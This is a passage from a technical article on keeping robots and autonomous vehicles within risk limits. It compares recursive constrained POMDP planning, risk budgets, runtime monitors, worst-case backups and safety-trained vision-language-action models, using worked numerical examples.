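| Tunnels | 50% | 1.61 | 31% | 1.22 | 0% | 1.03 |

In the simplified cave, replanning removed the violations but lost almost half the reward. At the start, the plan was to enter tunnel A whatever the sensor reported, so the rover skipped the detour and went to take a reading. When the sensor reported rock, the new plan had to avoid tunnel A. The average reward was 6.12, about half of 12, as would be expected if the rover earned the 12 only after a report of clear ground. ARCS accounted from the start for having to obey the limit later, so it chose the detour, for a reward of 10.

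Replanning still led to violations in all the other problems in the table. Ho and colleagues write that it reduced the violation rate, but their figures for the smallest RockSample problem show a rise from 51 to 78 per cent. A likely reason is that each new plan had to meet the remaining limit only on average, so the rover could again risk exceeding it at every replanning step.

Better sensors made little difference to CGCP, the standard method. Raising the accuracy of the observations in Tunnels from 80 to 95 per cent lowered its violation rate only from 50 to 49 per cent. The policy already had the information it needed to avoid the rocks, but it entered the most rewarding tunnel about half the time even when it observed rocks there.

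ARCS had no violations, as expected from its proof of admissibility, which assumes a correct model. But its rewards were not always competitive. On the largest RockSample problem in the table, ARCS earned 6.61 and replanning earned 11.17, a gap of about three standard errors. ARCS also earned the least of the three methods on Tiger and Tunnels.

A lower violation rate also does not necessarily mean less damage. In the simplified cave, the average cost was 5.00 for ARCS and 5.19 for CGCP, a difference that could be due to chance. The recursive limit replaced a gamble between a cost of 0 and a cost of 10 with a certain cost of 5. Under this limit the rover never plans to exceed its limit, but in this example it earns 2 fewer units of reward.

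### Limits of the algorithm

ARCS keeps a separate entry for every combination of belief and remaining limit, which makes large problems slow to solve. On a RockSample problem with 247,809 states, the policy it found in 300 seconds went straight to the exit without touching a rock. CGCP's policy did the same. In another test, with the limit raised to 1,000 so that it had no effect, ARCS earned 15.3 after 1,000 seconds on the problem with 3,201 states, while an ordinary POMDP planner earned 24.0.

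The algorithm may also fail to finish even when an admissible policy exists. To prove that a policy will stay within the limit forever, it assumes that the low-cost policy could incur its highest one-step cost, Cₘₐₓ, at every future step. The proof succeeds if

Cₘₐₓ ÷ (1 − γ) ≤ d

or if the low-cost policy has no further cost at all. With γ at 0.95 and a remaining limit of 1, Cₘₐₓ can be at most 0.05. If it were 0.1, the algorithm could guarantee only 13 more steps. This test is easy to pass for a rover that can park at no cost, but much harder for an aircraft, which faces some risk for as long as it stays in the air.

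The published version of ARCS limits the expected value of a single type of cost, although the underlying model allows several types. Ho and colleagues suggest that a limit on failure probability or another risk measure may suit some applications better, and that the recursive approach would help with those limits too.

### Later work

*Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* applies a similar idea to the weight a planner puts on cost. The usual online method adjusts a single weight for the whole search tree, which can lead to short-sighted choices. The paper's method gives each history its own weight, so the planner can treat cost differently after a report of rock than after a report of clear ground. This led to safer outcomes in tests on a small example and two large problems.

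ARCS works with finite sets of states, actions and observations. In *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024) developed a tree search for continuous ones. They object that if a planner enforces a limit only at the root of the tree, the behavior it plans for differs from what the robot will do when it replans. Their search removes unsafe actions throughout the tree, along with those actions' contribution to the stored averages. Every action left in the tree has passed the safety test, even if the robot has to stop planning early.

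That guarantee covers only the part of the tree the search has built so far. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) sets out a different form of the limit, in which the robot's whole sequence of future beliefs must satisfy a chosen condition with a probability of at least 1 − ε. The condition could concern the distance to an obstacle, for example.

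NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which helped fund the work of Ho and colleagues, presents recursively constrained planning as a contribution of its project on safety guarantees (JPL, 2025). In its project poster, JPL describes ordinary constrained POMDPs as hard to scale and prone to pathological behaviour.

When the system can observe its state, *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) proves that limits at every step can avoid the inconsistency. It calls a state viable if a safe action is available there, and every safe action leads only to viable states. Under the paper's assumptions, one deterministic policy is the best safe choice from every viable state. The planner can calculate it with the usual backward recursion over safe actions only.

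Guo and Wang (2026), in *Distinguish or Homogenize*, also apply a failure limit at each decision, but for a system that does not know which fault it faces. Their example is a rescue robot underground with 14 per cent of its battery left. Its sensors suggest either a methane leak or smoke from a fire. It can use 6 per cent of its battery to find out which, or the same amount to open ventilation doors so that one escape route works in both cases.

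The planner rejects a plan if its failure probability exceeds the limit, δ, under any fault that remains plausible. Among the plans that pass, it chooses the one with the highest worst-case chance of success. If none passes, it uses a prepared fallback that is acceptable for all the plausible faults, or the least risky option if there is no such fallback.

This would stop the robot from offsetting a high risk under one fault with a low risk under another. But the published algorithm compares plans against the same δ at every decision and, unlike the recursive limit, does not deduct the risk already taken, so the total risk over several decisions can exceed δ.

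## Keeping to the risk limit during execution

To deduct the risk it has already taken, a system has to go on estimating risk after it sets off. Eastwood and colleagues did not work out this part of their proposal. To stay within its limit on the way, a system needs four things from the planning stage:

- the risk model, which turns each new belief into a risk figure;
- the risk limit, with a record of how much of it remains;
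- the assumptions behind the original estimate, so that the system can notice when one of them no longer holds;
- a fallback, a prepared manoeuvre that leads to a safe state when no admissible action remains.

### When an observation overturns an approved plan

Suppose the risk of delivery plan C is 2 deaths per million missions if the landing site is empty and 102 if a crowd has gathered there. The company assumed a 1 per cent chance of a crowd, which gives the earlier figure of 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 102 = 3 deaths per million missions.

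On the approach, the drone's camera reports a crowd. The camera detects 90 per cent of real crowds but also gives a false alarm at 5 per cent of empty sites. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a crowd is now

(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15

and the risk of landing is about 17 per million, well above the limit of 10. A drone that carried only a route would land anyway. With the risk model and the limit on board, it would reject the landing, and it would then need somewhere else to go. It could also look again. If a second, independent look shows nobody, the probability of a crowd falls to about 2 per cent and the risk to about 4 per million, so the drone can land after all.

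The drone also needs the assumptions behind the plan. If the 1 per cent chance of a crowd applies only to weekdays, and the chance on a Saturday is 20 per cent, the risk of a Saturday flight is 22 per million before any camera data arrives. The drone can detect this higher risk only if the plan specifies that the 1 per cent figure is for weekdays.

### Why replanning within the limit is not enough

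Many vehicles use receding-horizon control, in which they plan several steps ahead, carry out the first step, observe the result and plan again. Applying the risk limit to every new plan is not always enough to keep the vehicle within that limit during execution. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a racetrack with two sharp bends.

Suppose a car must take two bends with at most a 10 per cent chance of crashing overall. Taking the first bend at 100 mph carries a 10 per cent chance of a crash, as does taking the second at 90 mph. Both bends are safe at 70 mph. The planner first decides to take the first bend at 100 mph and the second at 70 mph, which uses the whole limit. If the car gets through the first bend, the planner replans with a new 10 per cent limit and takes the second bend at 90 mph. The overall chance of a crash is therefore 0.1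 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 per cent, although each plan was within the limit when the planner made it.

Huang and colleagues prevent this with a risk budget. Their planner has to satisfy an "interval risk bound":

P(collision at some step up to T) ≤ ρ₀ + δT

Here ρ₀ is a fixed allowance and δ is an extra allowance for each step. Setting δ to zero gives a limit for a whole mission, while setting ρ₀ to zero gives a limit that grows steadily with time.

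The budget, ρ, starts at ρ₀. At each step the planner does the following:

1. For every future step of a candidate plan, it adds the probability of a collision at that step to the probability of a collision during an emergency stop begun there.
2. It picks the cheapest plan for which the sum over all steps is no more than ρ.
3. It subtracts the first step's share of the sum from ρ, carries out that step and observes the result.
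4. If no plan fits the budget, it brakes as hard as possible, or stays still if it has already stopped. It subtracts nothing, because it set aside the risk of this stop when it chose the previous step.
5. It adds δ to ρ.

### Three steps in numbers

Suppose a truck starts with a risk budget of 10 per million and gains 1 per million at each step. It plans two moves at a time. All risks in the table are per million.

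| Step | Budget | Plan | Collision risk, first move | Reserve for a stop after it | Risk and reserve, second move | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Fast | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | Accept |
| 2 | 6 | Fast | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | Reject |
| 2 | 6 | Slow | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | Accept |
| 3 | 5 | Slowest | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 | Reject and brake |

The first step uses 2 + 3 = 5 of the budget, which leaves 5, and the allowance of 1 raises it to 6. The fast plan no longer fits, so the truck slows down. The second step uses 2 and leaves 4, which the allowance raises to 5. At step 3 another vehicle pulls out, no plan fits, and the truck brakes. Its budget rises to 6, and it can move again when some plan fits. The truck has used 7 and has 6 left, for a total of 13, which equals the three-step bound of 10 + 3 × 1.

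By the union bound, the chance of a collision is at most the sum of the amounts the planner subtracts, which can never exceed ρ₀ + δT. This guarantee holds only if the risk model is right and the truck starts from a situation in which at least one plan fits.

The reserve for a stop is an average over everything the truck might observe next. At step 2 it was 1 per million. Suppose the chance that a vehicle would pull out was 1 in 100,000, and that braking fails to prevent a collision in one such case in ten. The product is 1 per million, so the reserve was correct, but once the vehicle has pulled out, the truck has a 10 per cent chance of hitting it. The bound applies to the mission's risk as assessed at the start, so an emergency stop may still be dangerous when the truck needs one.

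### The driving experiments

Huang and colleagues first simulated a T-junction in a trailer yard, where another vehicle turned left across the path of the vehicle they controlled. The risk limit was 1 per cent for the whole manoeuvre, which was high enough for collisions to appear in 1,000 runs.

| Planner | Collisions in 1,000 runs | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| One plan, no replanning | 7 | 24.68 |
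| Replanning, with the limit renewed each time | 1 | 24.18 |
| Replanning, with optimistic forecasts | 15 | 23.87 |
| Risk budget | 10 | 24.02 |

The optimistic planner assumes that its future observations will be the most likely ones. The paper concludes that only this planner broke the limit, but a true collision rate of 1 per cent could have produced its 15 collisions by chance. The risk-budget planner's 10 collisions are also consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.8 per cent. The planners' own risk calculations are stronger evidence, because they show that both of the other replanning methods sometimes took more risk than the budget allowed and that the risk-budget planner never did.

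In the second experiment, a tractor-trailer turned left between two others, one of which might turn or go straight. The risk limit was one in a million, which the paper equates to about one collision per year of operation, similar to the rate of human drivers in such yards. The risk-budget planner's average cost was 9.6 per cent lower than that of the planner that renewed its limit. Neither planner had a collision in 1,000 runs, but that is far too few runs to test the limit.

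The planner also controlled the speed of a real 12-tonne truck as it turned into an aisle. The other vehicles were virtual, for safety. The truck completed the turn within its risk budget and used most of it at the turning point.

### Does risk count as spent if nothing happens?

A limit on the risk of the whole mission requires the system to be more cautious for the rest of the trip after a dangerous manoeuvre, even if the manoeuvre harmed nobody. Most risky manoeuvres end well, so a planner that restored its risk budget after every success would nearly always have a full budget, as the racing car did at the second bend.

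Simple subtraction is slightly too strict. If the limit is r and the system has survived a risk of p, the amount it may still take is

(r − p) ÷ (1 − p)

If the risk limit is 19 per cent and the first bend carries a 10 per cent risk, dividing the survival probabilities (0.81 / 0.90) leaves a 10 per cent risk for the rest of the route, whereas subtracting the risks leaves 9 per cent. The difference is negligible when the risks are a few deaths per million.

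The reserves for stopping overstate the risk even more. In the worked example, 3 of the 7 units were reserved for stopping after the first move, which the truck never did. Without an allowance for each step, a long trip could use up the budget on such reserves even if the truck took little actual risk. But returning the reserve to the budget whenever the truck continues would break the guarantee, because the reserve has to cover the rare cases in which the truck does need to stop.

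A single budget is harder to justify when different people bear the risk at different times. Suppose a drone with a risk budget of 10 flies over a market and then a school. If it uses 9 over the market, it has 1 left for the school, but on the return flight it could use 9 over the school. How well the limit protects the children then depends on the direction of travel. Separate budgets for each group would solve this but make the planning problem harder.

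A risk budget can also encourage risk near the end of a mission. A drone with 8 units left and one street to cross may use them all to save a few seconds if its planner only minimises cost. If the objective also includes risk, priced at £5 per unit, the drone will use all 8 units only if doing so saves more than £40.

### Limits per mission, per hour and on average

A limit of 10 per million for each mission is not the same as a limit of 10 per million for each hour.

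| | Ten-minute flight | Three-hour flight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per million per mission | 10 | 10 |
| 10 per million per hour | 1.7 | 30 |

Under the mission limit, a drone that makes six ten-minute flights in an hour is allowed a total risk of 60 per million, and a company could double the permitted risk of a long trip by calling it two missions. An hourly limit removes both problems but gives less protection to anyone exposed throughout a long flight.

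An hourly limit also lets a vehicle build up a risk allowance by waiting. If a truck's allowance grows by 1 per million each minute, and crossing a busy junction carries a risk of 5 per million, the truck may have to wait five minutes before crossing. After eight hours parked with its planner running, it would have an allowance of 480 per million and could cross the same junction recklessly. Engineers could prevent this by capping the allowance.

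The size of δ is also easy to misjudge. In the truck trial, it was one in a million per step. If a step lasts one second, as in the simulations, the limit allows a collision probability of about 0.36 per cent over an hour of driving. The planner replanned 20 times a second, and if each replan adds another δ, the hourly figure is 7.2 per cent.

*Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses a sliding window, so only recent steps count. A step with a comfortable safety margin adds to the allowance, while a step with too small a margin counts as bad. The rationale is that a single bad step does not necessarily make the vehicle unsafe. Because the window excludes older steps, it can't limit the total risk over a mission as a mission budget does.

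Bernhard and Knoll (2021), in *Risk-Constrained Interactive Safety under Behavior Uncertainty for Autonomous Driving*, limit the expected share of driving time that a car spends closer to others than the safe distance. They chose this measure because human drivers also get too close some of the time, more often in rush hour, and because collisions are too rare to estimate by sampling. The time this limit allows depends on the length of the drive, since one second too close to another car is 10% of a ten-second manoeuvre but 1% of a hundred-second one.

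The measure is also unsuitable for collisions. In the paper's example, a car has a 10 per cent chance of a collision that ends the run at its second step. The collision takes up half of that run, so it counts as a risk of only 5 per cent. Bernhard and Knoll therefore add a separate requirement that the collision measure be close to zero.

Some planners keep to a risk limit only on average over time. *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* tests one that adjusts its penalty on risk as it gains experience. As the permitted contact rate fell from 30 to 2 per cent, the planner's actual rate fell from 26.8 to 1.1 per cent, and its average cost rose from 22.41 to 33.99. At intermediate limits, individual instances could exceed the limit even though the mean did not. An average limit may suit a warehouse operator who pays for scuffed boxes, but it gives little protection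 to a worker who meets the robot when the penalty is too low.

### Monitors and safety filters

A runtime monitor detects dangerous conditions and triggers a response. A safety filter, like the hard filters in the vehicle and quadrotor tests, replaces unsafe actions. Neither depends on how the planner chose the action.

Gleirscher traces the idea in robotics to at least 1988, when Sobek and Chatila proposed a monitor for obstacles that the planner had missed. The monitor triggers a local correction, and a second monitor checks that the correction has worked before the planner takes over again. The method of Machin and colleagues (2018) classifies states as safe, warning or catastrophic, and computes in advance the shortest series of interventions that leads from each warning state to a safe one.

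Gleirscher and Radu Calinescu designed a controller of this kind for a factory cell in which a robot works beside people. According to the University of Sheffield's *Planning* page, if someone enters the cell unexpectedly, the controller detects them, switches the machines to a suitable safety mode and warns them. Once the danger passes, it lets the interrupted task resume. Engineers check the controller against its safety requirements with probabilistic model checking, which computes the probability of specified events from a model of the cell.

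Monitors and filters can be much simpler than a planner, and a monitor with its own sensors may detect a hazard that the planner's risk model omits. But they normally assess the present situation rather than adding up risk over a mission. They can also intervene too late if the only safe choice was several steps earlier. Before it commits to a move, a risk-budget planner counts the risk of stopping, which is meant to avoid this problem.

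### Worst-case backups

Another approach is to plan with probabilities but keep a backup plan that would work in the worst case. *Risk in Stochastic and Robust Model Predictive Path-Following Control* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2023) mentions an earlier planner whose safety proof relies on such a backup. At each step, the planner may choose an efficient route only if the backup would still be available after that step. If it finds no acceptable route at the next step, it follows the backup.

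The alternative is to always plan for the worst case. Tolksdorf and colleagues compared this with probabilistic planning in simulations of a car following a path past a moving obstacle. They define risk at each moment as the expected severity of a collision. The worst-case planner instead uses the severity of the worst possible collision, however unlikely. If a collision would have a severity of 100 and a probability of one in a million, the probabilistic planner compares 0.0001 with its limit, while the worst-case planner compares 100.

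The worst-case planner was much more cautious and strayed further from its path. It could not adjust to different risk limits, and even moderate uncertainty about the obstacle led to undesirable driving. A worst-case backup confines this caution to emergencies, but the planner still has to keep the backup available, which can rule out efficient routes. The backup also depends on firm bounds on how other vehicles move, so a car that brakes harder than the assumed maximum can make it fail.

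### Risk structures

Gleirscher designed risk structures partly for use as monitors of this kind. Each risk factor includes "endangerments", events that lead towards a dangerous state, and "mitigations", events that lead away from one. By combining the factors, a robot can track several dangers at once and order the available responses by how much danger would remain after each.

A drone might have one risk factor for a low battery and another for people below. Landing reduces the first risk but can increase the second. A monitor with a separate rule for each danger might order the drone to land and stay in the air at the same time. A combined model lets engineers find the conflict beforehand and choose a response, such as flying to the nearest empty field.

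The framework starts from unclassified states and marks the dangerous ones as engineers identify them. Gleirscher calls this approach permissive and contrasts it with expanding a set of states known to be safe, which can be too restrictive. Under the permissive approach, a hazard that engineers overlooked doesn't trigger any response from the robot during operation.

### When no admissible action remains

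The methods differ most when every available action is too risky.

| Method | What the system does | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-budget planner | Brakes, then waits until a plan fits | Being safe once stopped |
| Safety filter | Needs a separate fallback if no replacement passes | A fallback outside the filter |
| Runtime monitor | Switches to a safety mode or heads for the nearest safe state | A safe state within reach |
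| Planner with a worst-case backup | Follows the stored backup | Correct bounds on what others can do |
| Risk structure | Takes a mitigation that leads to a less dangerous state | A complete list of hazards |

Huang and colleagues use "passive safety", under which a stationary vehicle counts as safe even if another vehicle hits it. This is reasonable in a trailer yard, where traffic is slow and other drivers expect trucks to stop, but on a motorway the planner would record no risk for a truck stopped in the fast lane.

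If stopping is dangerous, the planner has to compare it with the alternatives. Suppose a car on a motorway loses one of its sensors, and the risk limit for the rest of the trip is 10 per million. Stopping in the lane has a risk of 50 per million, driving on normally 40, and moving slowly to the hard shoulder 20. All three exceed the limit, so the planner can't use it to choose between them. The car should move to the hard shoulder because that is the least dangerous option, but the planner can identify it only if it can still estimate risk and uses that estimate as an objective.

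The planner also has to allow for this manoeuvre in advance. In the worked example, the slow plan at step 2 needed 5 units, including reserves of 1 and perhaps 2 for stopping. If reaching a hard shoulder instead took a reserve of 4 after each move, the plan would need up to 10 units, exceeding the budget of 6, and the truck would have had to leave the road sooner. An aircraft needs a still larger reserve because its fallback lasts until it lands.

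### Policies trained under a cost constraint

Many recent robots do not search for a plan during a mission. Some instead use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction such as "find a bowl and pick it up" and outputs the robot's next movements. Engineers can train a VLA to avoid danger, but the trained model need not output a risk estimate.

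Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, trained a vision-language-action model in simulated homes. The model earns a reward for completing tasks, subject to a limit on the expected total for each type of safety violation. Each violation adds 1 to the total for its type. The types include getting stuck in corners, hitting objects that are out of view, knocking over fragile items and touching dangerous equipment.

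During training, an adaptive Lagrange multiplier determines how heavily these violations are penalized. The table compares the result with FLaRe, an earlier method that trains for task performance without safety constraints.

| Task | FLaRe: success | FLaRe: cost per run | SafeVLA: success | SafeVLA: cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 12.36 | 86.5% | 1.85 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 7.08 | 92.8% | 0.37 |
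| Find and pick up | 60.5% | 43.36 | 63.7% | 8.08 |

Constrained training cut the total cost by about 84 per cent and slightly raised success on every task. In extreme failures, where completing the task may be impossible, the average cost was 2.20, against 71.68 for FLaRe, according to the *SafeVLA* project page. The trained robot still incurred an average cost of about 8 when it had to find and pick up an object, so the training greatly reduced harm but did not set a hard limit on any one run.

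Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, object not only that a limit on expected cost can hide serious violations, but also that a penalty that applies everywhere can make the robot too cautious even where it is safe. Their method trains a second network, a safety critic, to estimate whether the robot can still avoid every violation. Leaving out discounting, the value it estimates is

V(s) = the highest value, over all policies, of the smallest future safety margin

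Suppose a robot would have margins of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1 metres if it drove on, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 metres if it braked. The smallest margin is −0.1 for driving on and 0.2 for braking. V is the larger of these, 0.2, so the robot can still stay safe. During training, if the critic classifies the model's action as safe, the model learns only from the task reward. Otherwise it learns only how to make the action safer.

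Tayal and Nambi report costs 57 per cent lower than SafeVLA's on average across five test environments, and a success rate 13 percentage points higher. They then deploy the model without the critic. A robot trained this way may avoid many hazards, but it has no risk estimate to compare with a limit if conditions change.

*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) uses a vision-language model to score images for danger, but even during training the policy never receives those images and acts only on a list of measurements. In their survey of world models, Wang and colleagues write that a policy trained on a model's predictions may stop using the model once deployed but keep biases it learned from it.

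### What a check at run time adds

*VLSA* (2025) argues that training alone leaves a robot's behaviour dependent on the model's uncertain outputs, so it proposes a layer that enforces explicit constraints while the robot acts. *SafeDojo* (2026) criticises run-time methods for not teaching the model to avoid costs far in the future, and trains it on costs that a video model predicts. The two approaches can work together.

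*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer et al., 2026) tested such a combination on SafeVLA's tasks. It added a check called VICS-G to models trained for performance ("base") and models trained for safety ("safe"), without retraining them. VICS-G intervenes if the model's chosen action repeats one that has just failed or caused a collision, or breaks certain explicit rules. It then ranks the model's likely actions by how strongly the model favours each one, how safe the next movement looks, and whether the robot can probably finish safely afterwards.

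The third consideration addresses what the paper calls a "safe dead end". A robot might enter a narrow gap without touching anything but then have no safe way to complete its task. For comparison, the researchers tested a simpler check based on the model's preference and the safety of the next movement.

| Task and model | Model alone: success | Cost | With VICS-G: success | Cost | With simpler check: success | Cost |
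|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up, base | 89.4% | 1.66 | 89.4% | 1.63 | 77.5% | 0.93 |
| Pick up, safe | 92.5% | 0.40 | 93.1% | 0.34 | 85.0% | 0.26 |
| Find, base | 78.0% | 7.97 | 75.5% | 3.39 | 67.5% | 0.93 |
| Find, safe | 85.0% | 1.12 | 85.0% | 0.86 | 81.5% | 0.26 |
| Find and pick up, base | 48.8% | 15.05 | 51.2% | 10.78 | 30.8% | 2.97 |
| Find and pick up, safe | 57.0% | 3.47 | 55.8% | 3.01 | 36.6% | 1.74 |

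The safety-trained models had costs 76 to 86 per cent below those of the base models. Adding VICS-G cut the remaining cost by 13 to 24 per cent, with little change in success. Training therefore accounts for most of the improvement here, but the check still helped. The simpler check reduced costs much further, partly because the robot completed fewer tasks and its runs were shorter.

VICS-G does not enforce a risk limit. Its score is not a calibrated probability, and if no alternative passes its tests, the robot carries out the model's original action, which a safety fallback would block. The check also receives safety costs directly from the simulator, whereas a real robot would have to infer them from its sensors.

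A version called VICS-R comes closer to using a risk estimate. At one early decision in a run, it simulates four continuations for each of up to three actions and picks the action most likely to lead to completion with no violations. On the find-and-pick-up task, the number of runs that succeeded without a violation rose from 48 to 52 of 172 (27.9 to 30.2 per cent). This is a small gain, and four simulations per action are too few to distinguish a risk of 10 per million from one of 10 per cent.

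A calibrated risk estimate would let the operator tighten the limit without retraining the model. If a regulator halved the delivery company's limit to 5 per million, a drone that still estimated risk could reject plan D at once. A drone for which the old limit was used only in training would behave as before until the company retrained and retested it. Nguyen and colleagues handle a limit on the whole mission by including the remaining budget in the state, as Ho and colleagues do with their recursive limit.
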